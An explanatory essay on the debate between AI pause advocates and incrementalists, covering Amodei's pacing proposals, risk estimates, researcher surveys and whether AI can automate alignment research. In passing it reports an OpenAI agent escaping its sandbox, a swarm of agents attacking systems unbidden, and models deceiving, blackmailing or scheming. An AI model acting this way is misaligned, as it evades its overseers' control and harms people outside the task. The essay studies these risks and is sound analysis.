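# Why AI pause advocates and incrementalist safety strategists disagree

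## Who wants to pause AI, who prefers smaller steps, and what does each propose?

The AI pause debate is about whether companies should stop building more capable artificial intelligence or keep building it while they and governments make it safer. Most people in the debate think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly as severe as human extinction. Pause advocates want companies to stop developing frontier AI, the most capable general AI models at a given time, until someone can show that it is safe. Incrementalists prefer partial steps, such as testing, reporting laws, slower progress, and safety work inside the companies.

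Much of the worry is about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that such a system would be aligned, meaning that it would pursue the aims its developers intend even when nobody is watching. The dispute sharpened in 2026 because companies began to see recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable ones with less and less human work. If that process speeds up, there will be less time to solve alignment.

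A pause, or halt, stops the development of more capable frontier AI, either for a fixed time or until some condition is met. Pacing slows the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. A conditional pause is a commitment to stop only if a stated danger sign or capability appears, so a developer who makes one keeps working in the meantime. Some of the apparent disagreement comes from people on every side using these terms loosely.

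The rest comes from cruxes. A crux is a belief that, if changed, would also change the person's conclusion. For example, someone who opposes a pause only because they expect China to race ahead during it should switch sides if they become convinced that China would stop too. If someone would oppose the pause either way, their belief about China isn't a crux, even if they often cite it.

### From a forum debate to company policy

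In September 2023, half a year after an open letter called for a six-month pause, Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism organised a debate about pausing on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Every participant thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause was, whether it was possible, and whether it would help, the blogger Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. They agreed to some extent on enforcement, which would have governments ban models trained with more computing power than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, track high-performance chips at home, and refuse to export them to countries that did not take part.

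Beyond that, Alexander counted five positions:

- A simple pause, in which companies stop for six months or somewhat longer. Many participants had signed the open letter, yet the organisers could not find one person to defend this.
- A surgical pause, which starts just before dangerous AI arrives and lasts almost as long as the lead over the next developer. If China were two years behind, the West would pause for a shade under two years. The weakness is that nobody may know when the danger is close or how long the lead is.
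- A regulatory pause, which David Manheim favoured. Development of frontier models stops until governments have set up an agency to vet them, much as the US Food and Drug Administration vets medicines.
- A total stop, lasting perhaps decades.
- No pause at all. Nora Belrose argued that a pause would backfire, partly by moving research to countries and laboratories that care less about safety.

Because "pause" had so many meanings, a person could support one version and oppose another. Manheim concluded afterwards that the terms had misled people, and that many critics of a pause were attacking something its supporters did not propose. He also thought most of the disagreement was "predictive, rather than about values". Optimists about alignment opposed a pause, while most pessimists were open to evidence that particular systems were safe. If Manheim was right, evidence could in principle bring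 the two camps together. But this was one participant's reading of a small debate, and by Alexander's account most of the others posted a manifesto and never engaged with anyone else's.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic; Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI; and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

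That is a modest request. The signatories wanted the means to slow AI development put in place, but left open when anyone should use them. They did not ask any company to pause or slow down, and they named no capability at which work should stop and no body to enforce a stop. Their reason was that each company and each country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. The personal comments below the statement vary a good deal. John Schulman, chief scientist of the company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing coordination mechanisms before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wanted everyone to slow it together. A pause advocate and an incrementalist could both sign the shared text in good conscience, which probably helps explain the number of signatures.

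By mid-September, the heads of several companies were personally calling for slower progress. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, reported that Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk had all done so within days of one another. But some technology leaders bristled at the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own, according to Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*.

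The most detailed plan, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company takes in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to this step whatever its rivals did. Huamani reported that OpenAI made the same commitment. Second, companies in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, though some of this is legally difficult without government support. Third, the United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, above all China,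 to the extent that each side can verify what the other does.

Amodei added a disclaimer that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and pause advocates have used the substance of it against him ever since.

 Their complaint is exactly that he means it.

On 30 November he turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, listed five principles:

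1. Risk assessment. A company would assess alignment, monitoring and security risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, and also a training run or internal use, if the risk to the public were unacceptable.
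3. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company would have to accept what Anthropic had volunteered for.
4. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After finishing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait.
5. Pacing the frontier. An agency would hold back models that reached certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

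The fifth principle uses thresholds, whereas in September Amodei had left open the option of capping the computing power that companies use for capabilities research. According to Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, Amodei now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer.

Amodei also announced two voluntary measures, described in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. It has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Amodei called that delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

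How substantial the slowdown is depends on whether one counts the delay to one company's training or the extra time the world gets to prepare. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated the effects with its own model, and Eli Lifland (2026) reports the results in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps to it throughout, delays the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027, applied to every incremental improvement, would delay that milestone by about two months. These figures are medians of very wide distributions, and Lifland thinks the one for the six-week delay is slightly too low.

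### The positions in December 2026

The strictest proposal is a global ban on building superintelligence. People who favour it think an AI could deceive the regulators who test it, or be so dangerous that even testing it could end in disaster. Alexander paraphrased their conclusion in 2023 as "maybe the only option is a total stop". Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group focused on the dangers of superintelligence, defended a total stop in that year's debate.

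Others demand a stop without proposing a full plan for one. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Häggström first likened Amodei's plan to slowing to 50 km/h, but revised the figure to 85 after the November essay. Häggström's response to either speed is "You need to stop the car!" Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, holds that stopping dangerous AI soon is "way, way, way more important" than making sure not to stop it too much.

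At the DealBook Summit in New York on 18 November, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). Narrow systems would be exempt, such as voice models and AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models, and would spend the pause making those models more reliable and secure and helping to patch critical infrastructure. Hendrycks used to favour narrow technical rules, but he says years of resistance from the companies defeated them, and he now wants "a more blunt intervention".

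The AI Futures Project also wants an immediate pause, but as a first step toward an international slowdown. Lifland writes that the best course is to "pause AI R&D as soon as possible", which would gain time and show China that the United States is serious. The United States would then try to negotiate the slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed set on racing to superintelligence regardless, the United States would return to something like pacing, resuming development as slowly as it could without losing while it looked for ways to slow China down.

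OpenAI's current position comes closest to a conditional pause. In *People must remain in control of the future*, also of 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman write that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. They propose perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

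Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, uses "conditional" in another sense. He proposes that one company stop its capabilities research now, move the staff to alignment and product work, and invite others to follow. The condition is for ending the pause: "training resumes if the pause does not cause others to pause". Elsewhere, "conditional pause" may refer to a condition for either starting or ending the pause.

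Amodei favors pacing AI development without pausing it. He calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely.

The mildest position relies on reporting and testing laws alone. Amodei was close to this position as recently as January 2026, when he presented California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as early templates. Both laws make large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Quartz described his aim at the time as regulation "designed to buy time rather than freeze progress". He has since moved towards stronger measures, and Hendrycks, with his narrow technical rules, has moved much further. Both men started from small steps and now find them insufficient.

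### Where the camps overlap

Scott Alexander is a pause advocate on what governments should do but is much closer to the incrementalists on what a single company should do. He supports a global pause and opposes stopping unilaterally, a strategy he calls SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"). Critics have sometimes read his opposition as a case for racing. In a reply quoted by Ben Pace (2026) in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander says his first choice is that "everyone including governments agree on a mutual pause", and his second is that the companies most concerned about alignment work out a pause among themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, rejects most of Alexander's argument but still finds the practical differences "smaller than they may at first appear".

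The two sides agree on legislation more than their rhetoric suggests. Lifland fully supports Amodei's first three principles and considers the waiting period promising, though too short. They disagree about how to carry out the fifth principle, where the AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power used for AI research than set capability thresholds. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and does not want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with him on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a largely critical review.

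Amodei's own proposals also allow for more stopping than the word "pacing" implies. Under his second and fifth principles, a government agency could forbid a training run, which Parekh likens to a licence to train. If every frontier company hit a threshold before its safeguards were ready, the result would be a legally enforced pause. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. One company has already stopped temporarily. After an AI agent at OpenAI broke out of a sandbox (a sealed-off training environment) in September, the company suspended training and testing of its strongest models, Constantin reported.

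The camps still disagree about the default. Pause advocates would stop now and make developers prove safety before they restart, while Amodei would continue more slowly and stop if an assessment found a danger. They differ on this because they disagree about how much work remains. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks reducing them that far would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore require an international agreement.

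The dispute has nine cruxes. People disagree about how probable a catastrophe is, how much extra time would improve safety, and how soon dangerous systems will arrive. They also disagree about whether progress would catch up once a pause ended, for instance because of a compute overhang, in which computing power accumulates unused during the pause and allows a sudden jump afterwards. Some believe that governments could agree on a halt and enforce it, while others consider that politically hopeless. Some fear that a halt might never end or might give governments too much power. People disagree sharply about whether one company or country should stop if the rest carry on. The last two cruxes are whether anyone should trust the companies' safety work and promises, and whether a worried person can achieve more by working inside the companies or by putting pressure on them from outside.

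## Is the disagreement about how likely catastrophe is?

The disagreement is partly about how likely catastrophe is. People who put the chance above 80% tend to want a halt, and people who put it at 1 or 2% tend to oppose one. But many well-informed people give an estimate between 10% and 50%, and in that range it is hard to guess someone's side from their estimate. Their position then depends a lot on what they think a push for a halt would achieve, and what damage it would do if it failed.

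### What people estimate

Researchers call such an estimate a p(doom), for "probability of doom". Prominent pause advocates give high estimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), at over 95% and Hendrycks at over 80%. Klainerman notes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) that Irving puts the probability of human extinction at about 50%.

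People who work at the AI companies also give risk estimates that would be alarming in any other industry. Amodei has put the chance that things go "really quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilisation at 10–25%. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade above 10%, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10% for extinction and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave a figure of 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown.

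Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, give estimates close to Amodei's, at 10–20% and 20% respectively. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Yann LeCun, a third pioneer, at below 0.01%. According to Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, LeCun regards any figure as a wild guess but thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Belrose, who argued against a pause in the 2023 debate, put the risk from a technical failure of alignment at 1–2%.

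### What surveys of AI researchers found

The most useful survey is now three years old. In October 2023 a team led by Katja Grace questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in top AI venues, and Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The team split the respondents at random between three versions of a question about extinction:

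- 1,321 people gave the probability that future advances in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it in a "similarly permanent and severe" state of disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%.
- 655 people answered the same question for the next 100 years only. The median was 5% and the mean 14.4%.
- 661 people gave the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause such an outcome. The median was 10% and the mean 19.4%.

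These answers are inconsistent, because extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any means. Since the groups were random, the wording probably raised the last answer. Wording can have a much larger effect than this. In a Forecasting Research Institute study, college graduates' estimates differed by nearly a factor of a million depending on how the question was asked.

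The 5% is not a consensus either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers to the first version ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk put the same question to 241 AI models. Their median answer was 10%, and they agreed with one another far more closely than the researchers did. But the models probably repeat what people have written, including this survey, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

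Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. Grace defends the sample in the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which runs the survey, noting that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". More tellingly, respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. That is fairly good evidence that a worried minority did not produce the result. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argued in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the framing of the questions favours high answers. The jump from 5% to 10% suggests that this criticism has some merit.

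Researchers at University College London surveyed over 4,000 AI researchers and found that existential threat was not their main concern, as Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* This is consistent with a median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction, because a person can hold that estimate and still worry more about disinformation. The London survey also had a response rate of 4%, according to AI Impacts.

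Estimates depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer between 40% and 60% from the audience at a public event at Harvard, who were asked nearly the same question as the first group above. The audience had chosen to attend, the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question, and AI had advanced considerably since 2023.

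Grace's team also asked researchers what rate of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. By November 2026, more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). The two surveys had different questions and respondents, so comparing them gives at best a hint that opinion has moved.

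### Why the numbers are hard to compare

"Doom" may mean that everyone dies, that civilisation collapses, or that humans survive but permanently lose control of their future. Hubinger and Nanda were talking about extinction. Amodei's phrase covers a much wider range of disasters, so someone with the same beliefs might give a much lower probability for extinction alone.

Catastrophe can look likely even within a few years if it is defined broadly enough. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues consulted 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophe by 2030. But the study counted a million deaths, or financial losses of more than $100 billion, as a catastrophe,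 so a severe enough cyberattack could qualify without threatening humanity's survival.

The date attached to an estimate also matters, because a 10% chance of catastrophe within a decade is more urgent than a 10% chance at some point in the future. Many published estimates have no date. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Christiano gave no percentage, but the warning is more useful to someone deciding whether to stop now than the undated 46% next to Christiano's name in *The AI Risk Spectrum*.

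Differing assumptions about policy cause the most trouble for the pause debate. Williams' 70% forecast assumes that nobody regulates AI or slows it down. Someone who accepted that forecast but expected governments to step in would give a lower overall number. Williams would look like a pessimist and the other person a moderate, even though they disagreed only about politics. Saeri and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for two sets of estimates, one for business as usual and one in which governments and companies adopt practical safeguards.

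Hinton himself says, also in Scribner, that anybody who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". That seems right about the exact figures. But someone who says 95% and someone who says 1% plainly understand the technology differently, and it is more useful to examine how they understand it than to compare their numbers.

### How hard is alignment?

The highest estimates rest on an argument from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) quote the argument at length in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* to reject it.

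The argument begins with training, where developers reward the behaviour they want but don't choose the motives that produce it. Many different goals could lead a model to act friendly, and most of them would have terrible results if a far more capable system pursued them hard. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which shaped humans to pass on their genes but produced a species that loves ice cream. They think a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

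Testing is also a problem, because engineers can experiment safely only on an AI that is too weak to kill everyone. Their methods must work the first time on one that is strong enough to do so, since nobody would be left to fix a failure. If this is right, being more careful helps a company very little, because anyone who builds superintelligence with current methods would lose control of it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal from MIRI researchers, therefore calls for a halt that covers every relevant company and government.

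Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who run the AI company Mechanize, dispute both steps. Evolution could influence human motives only through the genome, which holds very little information compared with a brain. Training adjusts every parameter of a neural network directly, so they think it resembles how a person learns during life. They argue that you do get what you train for, in the sense that someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

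They also deny that a sharp line will separate AI too weak to resist control from AI that can destroy humanity. They expect AI systems to pass through a middle stage and compare it to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world. Developers can find and fix problems at that stage, as they have with cars and planes. Language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 through this process. Belrose cited similar evidence in 2023, noting that training with human feedback had turned hard-to-control language models into helpful assistants.

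Their main complaint is that no observation seems to count against the MIRI theory. If a model misbehaves, that confirms it has alien drives, and if it behaves well, it may be pretending. They compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone. The misbehaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares cite, such as blackmail, cheating and antisemitism, also looks distinctly human to them.

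Readers on the EA Forum answered the last point well by arguing that human motives don't guarantee safety, since a human who suddenly became superintelligent might also be a disaster for everyone else. They also argued that we should expect some dangerous behaviour to appear only once a system is capable enough to get away with it, so good behaviour from weaker systems is poor evidence about stronger ones. Critics of Belrose similarly objected in 2023 that training with human feedback teaches a model to play a nicer character without making it share its developers' aims. These replies show that current evidence can't rule out the MIRI view, but not that misalignment is close to certain, which an estimate above 95% requires.

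Both sides can cite events in 2026 as evidence. Scribner points to recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, and OpenAI had to suspend work on its strongest models after an agent escaped its sandbox. An optimist can reply that this is the predicted middle stage, in which systems sometimes resist control but do limited damage, and people have a chance to respond. That reply is fair as long as the middle stage lasts long enough for people to develop fixes, and those fixes keep working on stronger models.

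Amodei takes neither side and rejects the idea that building AI is like "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. In his view, the risk of losing control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He also expects well-made AI to help defend against AI that others build carelessly. He thinks good choices on all of this would make the risks "very small", though never zero.

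He also disputes MIRI's picture of what an AI would want. In January 2026 he argued that it assumes a single narrow goal pursued with perfect consistency, whereas real models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence with a hundred goals could be just as deadly as one with a single goal, if none of the hundred required living humans.

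A more practical problem is that Amodei's optimism depends on people making the right choices. He calls the risk "very small" only if they do, and his earlier estimate of 10–25% suggests that he doesn't count on it. Every company that can build such a system has to make those choices, under pressure from competitors. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues consulted thought practical safeguards would help, but they still gave five kinds of risk more than a 10% chance of catastrophe with those safeguards in place. That study defined catastrophe loosely, so its findings are a reason to question Amodei's confidence but don't refute it.

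If Amodei is right that choices determine the risk, then a p(doom) is partly a forecast of what people will do. That estimate alone isn't enough to decide whether to push for a halt, which requires comparing the risk if people push for one with the risk if they don't.

### Why people who agree on the risk can disagree about a halt

One of Scott Alexander's main worries is that a push for a halt may fail and leave the world worse off. In Mowshowitz's summary of his view, a global pause probably won't happen, so in a large share of the good futures the race continues and companies align their systems anyway. Some tactics that make a pause more likely also make those futures less likely, for instance by driving worried staff out of the companies that care most about alignment.

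A simple formula brings the considerations together:

**Value of pushing for a halt = (chance it succeeds × fall in risk) − (chance it fails × rise in risk from the failed attempt) − cost of delay**

The main harm of delay is that people go without the benefits of better AI, such as new medicines, while they wait. The example below leaves out this harm, and all its numbers are illustrative.

Suppose two people both put the probability of catastrophe at 25%. They agree that a push for a halt has a 10% chance of success and that a successful halt would cut the risk to 10%. The expected gain is 10% of 15 percentage points, or 1.5 points. They disagree only about how much a failed push would raise the risk. One thinks it would add 1 point. With a 90% chance of failure, that is an expected loss of 0.9 points, which leaves a net gain of 0.6. The other thinks it would add 2 points. The expected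 loss is then 1.8 points, so the push would raise the overall risk by 0.3 points.

So the first person should campaign for a halt and the second should oppose the campaign, even though they have the same p(doom) and would both welcome a halt if offered one. The second person should also support the campaign if they changed their political forecast slightly and put its chance of success at 12% or more instead of 10%.

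Mowshowitz accepts that pushing for a pause can backfire in this way but thinks many of these actions help in both cases. If a failed campaign still left companies more cautious, the second term in the formula would be a gain, and pushing for a pause would be worthwhile however small its chance of success. Nobody has measured this effect, and people disagree about whether it is positive or negative.

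A very high or very low starting risk changes the result. In the example a successful halt removed three-fifths of the risk. The table applies the same fraction to starting risks of 2% and 80%, again with a 10% chance of success:

| Starting risk | Fall in risk if the halt succeeds | Net value if failure adds 1 point | Net value if failure adds 2 points | Chance of success needed to break even if failure adds 2 points |
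|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2 points | −0.8 | −1.7 | about 63% |
| 25% | 15 points | +0.6 | −0.3 | about 12% |
| 80% | 48 points | +3.9 | +3.0 | 4% |

At 80%, a campaign for a pause is worth trying even if it is unlikely to succeed, whether failure would add 1 point of risk or 2. This assumes that a failed campaign adds the same number of points whatever the starting risk. If the damage grew in proportion to the starting risk, 2 points would become 6.4, and the campaign would again make things slightly worse. But someone who puts the risk at 80% usually believes that safety work during a race is likely to fail anyway. A failed campaign could then do little further harm to that work, so it makes sense to assume the damage is small.

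If the chance of catastrophe is 2%, even a halt that was certain to succeed would lower it by only 1.2 percentage points. The harm from delay, or any new danger the halt created, could easily outweigh that. Belrose, who put the chance at 1–2%, thought the risk of tyranny from an enforced global pause mattered more than the risk of misaligned AI.

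## How much safety would extra time buy, and when is it worth most?

Extra time makes AI safer only if people have something useful to do with it. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that the question about a pause had always been "what would you do with the extra time?", and that in 2023 nobody had a good answer. Models then could not act coherently in the world on their own and were capable of little deception, cheating or hacking. Studying them to learn how to align a dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

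He thinks there is a good answer now, because current models are capable enough to misbehave in ways that resemble what people fear from later ones. This makes them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes slowing down could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if it gained even a year or two before models reached critical capabilities and researchers spent that time on alignment.

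Two developments persuaded Amodei that a slowdown was also necessary. Since about the summer of 2026, AI has advanced drastically faster, mainly through recursive self-improvement. Then a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

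His account of 2023 is reasonable about technical research, but it leaves out politics. The regulatory pause that Manheim proposed that year would have given governments time to set up an agency, which didn't require capable models. That work is slow, as Amodei acknowledges in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree. Three more years of preparation could have been valuable even if alignment researchers had learned nothing during them. Extra time is worth more to political work the earlier it comes, even though it helps research most when the available models resemble the dangerous ones.

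The bacteria argument can also be repeated indefinitely. In 2028 someone could use it to say the models of 2026 were too primitive to learn from. It fails today only because researchers already have plenty of relevant misbehaviour to study. Anyone who rejected a pause on these grounds in 2023 should say how much misbehaviour is enough.

### Would safety research stall without new models?

Belrose argued in 2023 that a pause would damage alignment research. Engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time, so they build it, watch what goes wrong and correct it. During a pause, researchers could test their ideas only on models no more powerful than GPT-4, which Belrose thought developers could already align fairly well.

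Belrose's evidence was the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Alignment researchers then had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, and they worked on theory, philosophical arguments and toy problems. Belrose thought little of this work helped and some of it misled people for years. A pause, Belrose argued, would bring back that "winter", in which plausible but false ideas become orthodoxy because no experiment can refute them. Belrose also thought alignment and capabilities work were almost inseparable, so nobody could stop one and expect the other to flourish.

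The history supports a weaker conclusion, because researchers before 2020 had no capable models, while a pause today would leave them with many. Researchers today also seem to have plenty to do. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic study from earlier in 2026, that they have far more exciting research directions than people to pursue them. If a shortage of researchers is holding alignment back, a pause in capabilities would let existing researchers work through the backlog.

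Researchers can also learn from models far behind the frontier. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study from August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner looked for ways to correct misbehaviour in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The corrections still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. That is evidence against Belrose's strongest claim, although the step from today's models to superintelligence would be much bigger. Chen and colleagues also warn that some failures may first appear at the frontier, or may be so minor in weaker models that nobody has built a test for them.

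Belrose's remaining argument is that a pause would have diminishing returns. The first year would probably be productive, but the tenth might not be unless researchers had found a way to learn about systems they were not allowed to build. This is a problem for anyone who thinks alignment needs ten years.

### A year or two, or many years?

The AI Futures Project thinks safety research needs much more time. Lifland writes that researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligent AI. His estimate already takes into account the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI, though he calls those plans "nebulous".

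This doesn't directly contradict Amodei's September claim, because the two men were aiming for different levels of safety. An extra year or two might cut the risk of catastrophe from, say, 25% to 10%, which would be a great reduction but still leave a risk that hardly anyone would accept from another technology. Mowshowitz's conflict is with the November essay, where Amodei says that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that running a company with moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence.

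Gould and Bostock (2026) conclude in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that Amodei's proposals, in their current form, would gain less than the extra year he wants.

Nicholas Decker, who writes about economics, argues in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026) that no amount of time would make people certain that an AI isn't secretly scheming. The system is too large for humans to check by hand, and the AI models that check it might be scheming too. So a pause until alignment is solved would be permanent. Decker compares this uncertainty to language, where people communicate well enough even though nobody can prove that another person understands them.

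This is a good objection to anyone who demands proof, but Lifland asks for high confidence, which people have in aircraft and bridges without proving that they will never fail. Still, the number of years needed depends on how much evidence one demands, and the camps have not agreed on that, which accounts for some of the dispute over "a year or two" and "many years".

The rest of the disagreement is largely about how much of the safety work AI can do. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that making superintelligence safe will plausibly take a huge amount of difficult work, and that humans may be too slow and too few to do it in time. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he therefore hopes for AI that does alignment research at least as well as the top human experts, and much faster.

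A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose alignment would take ten years at today's speed, and AI could make some share of the work, *p*, ten times as fast. If the remaining work has to wait for people, the total time in years is:

**10 × [(1 − *p*) + *p*/10]**

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Total time |
|---|---|
| None | 10 years |
| 50% | 5.5 years |
| 80% | 2.8 years |
| 95% | about 1.5 years |
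| All of it | 1 year |

If the work would take people ten years without AI, and AI can help with 80% of it, the rest still takes people two years, however fast the AI is. Someone who starts from ten years and believes a year or two would be enough therefore has to think that AI can take over nearly all of the work. The numbers are illustrative, but with any others the slowest part would also soon take up most of the time.

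### Can AI do the safety research?

The August study by Chen and colleagues is the best evidence that AI can do a good deal of it. They chose ten known alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and obeying harmful requests when a jailbreak prompt tricks the model into ignoring its safety training. Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel on each failure.

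Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained the small target model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the outcome on three to five benchmarks. The agents could read one another's results before trying again, and they repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours. The rules forbade copying a stronger model's behaviour, and a method that clearly damaged the target model's general abilities did not count.

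For all ten failures, the winning method also improved the model's score on a test that the agents had not seen. The team then compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who worked on seven of the failures and had up to eight hours to devise methods. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, while the humans closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

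The comparison is biased in the agents' favour, because the humans handed in an idea and never got to improve it, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so includes some luck. The check on general abilities was also lenient. The corrected models followed instructions less well in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five, but the samples were too small to tell such drops from chance. Chen and colleagues see a division of labour rather than a direct contest, with people choosing what to measure and agents searching for methods on a scale that people can't match.

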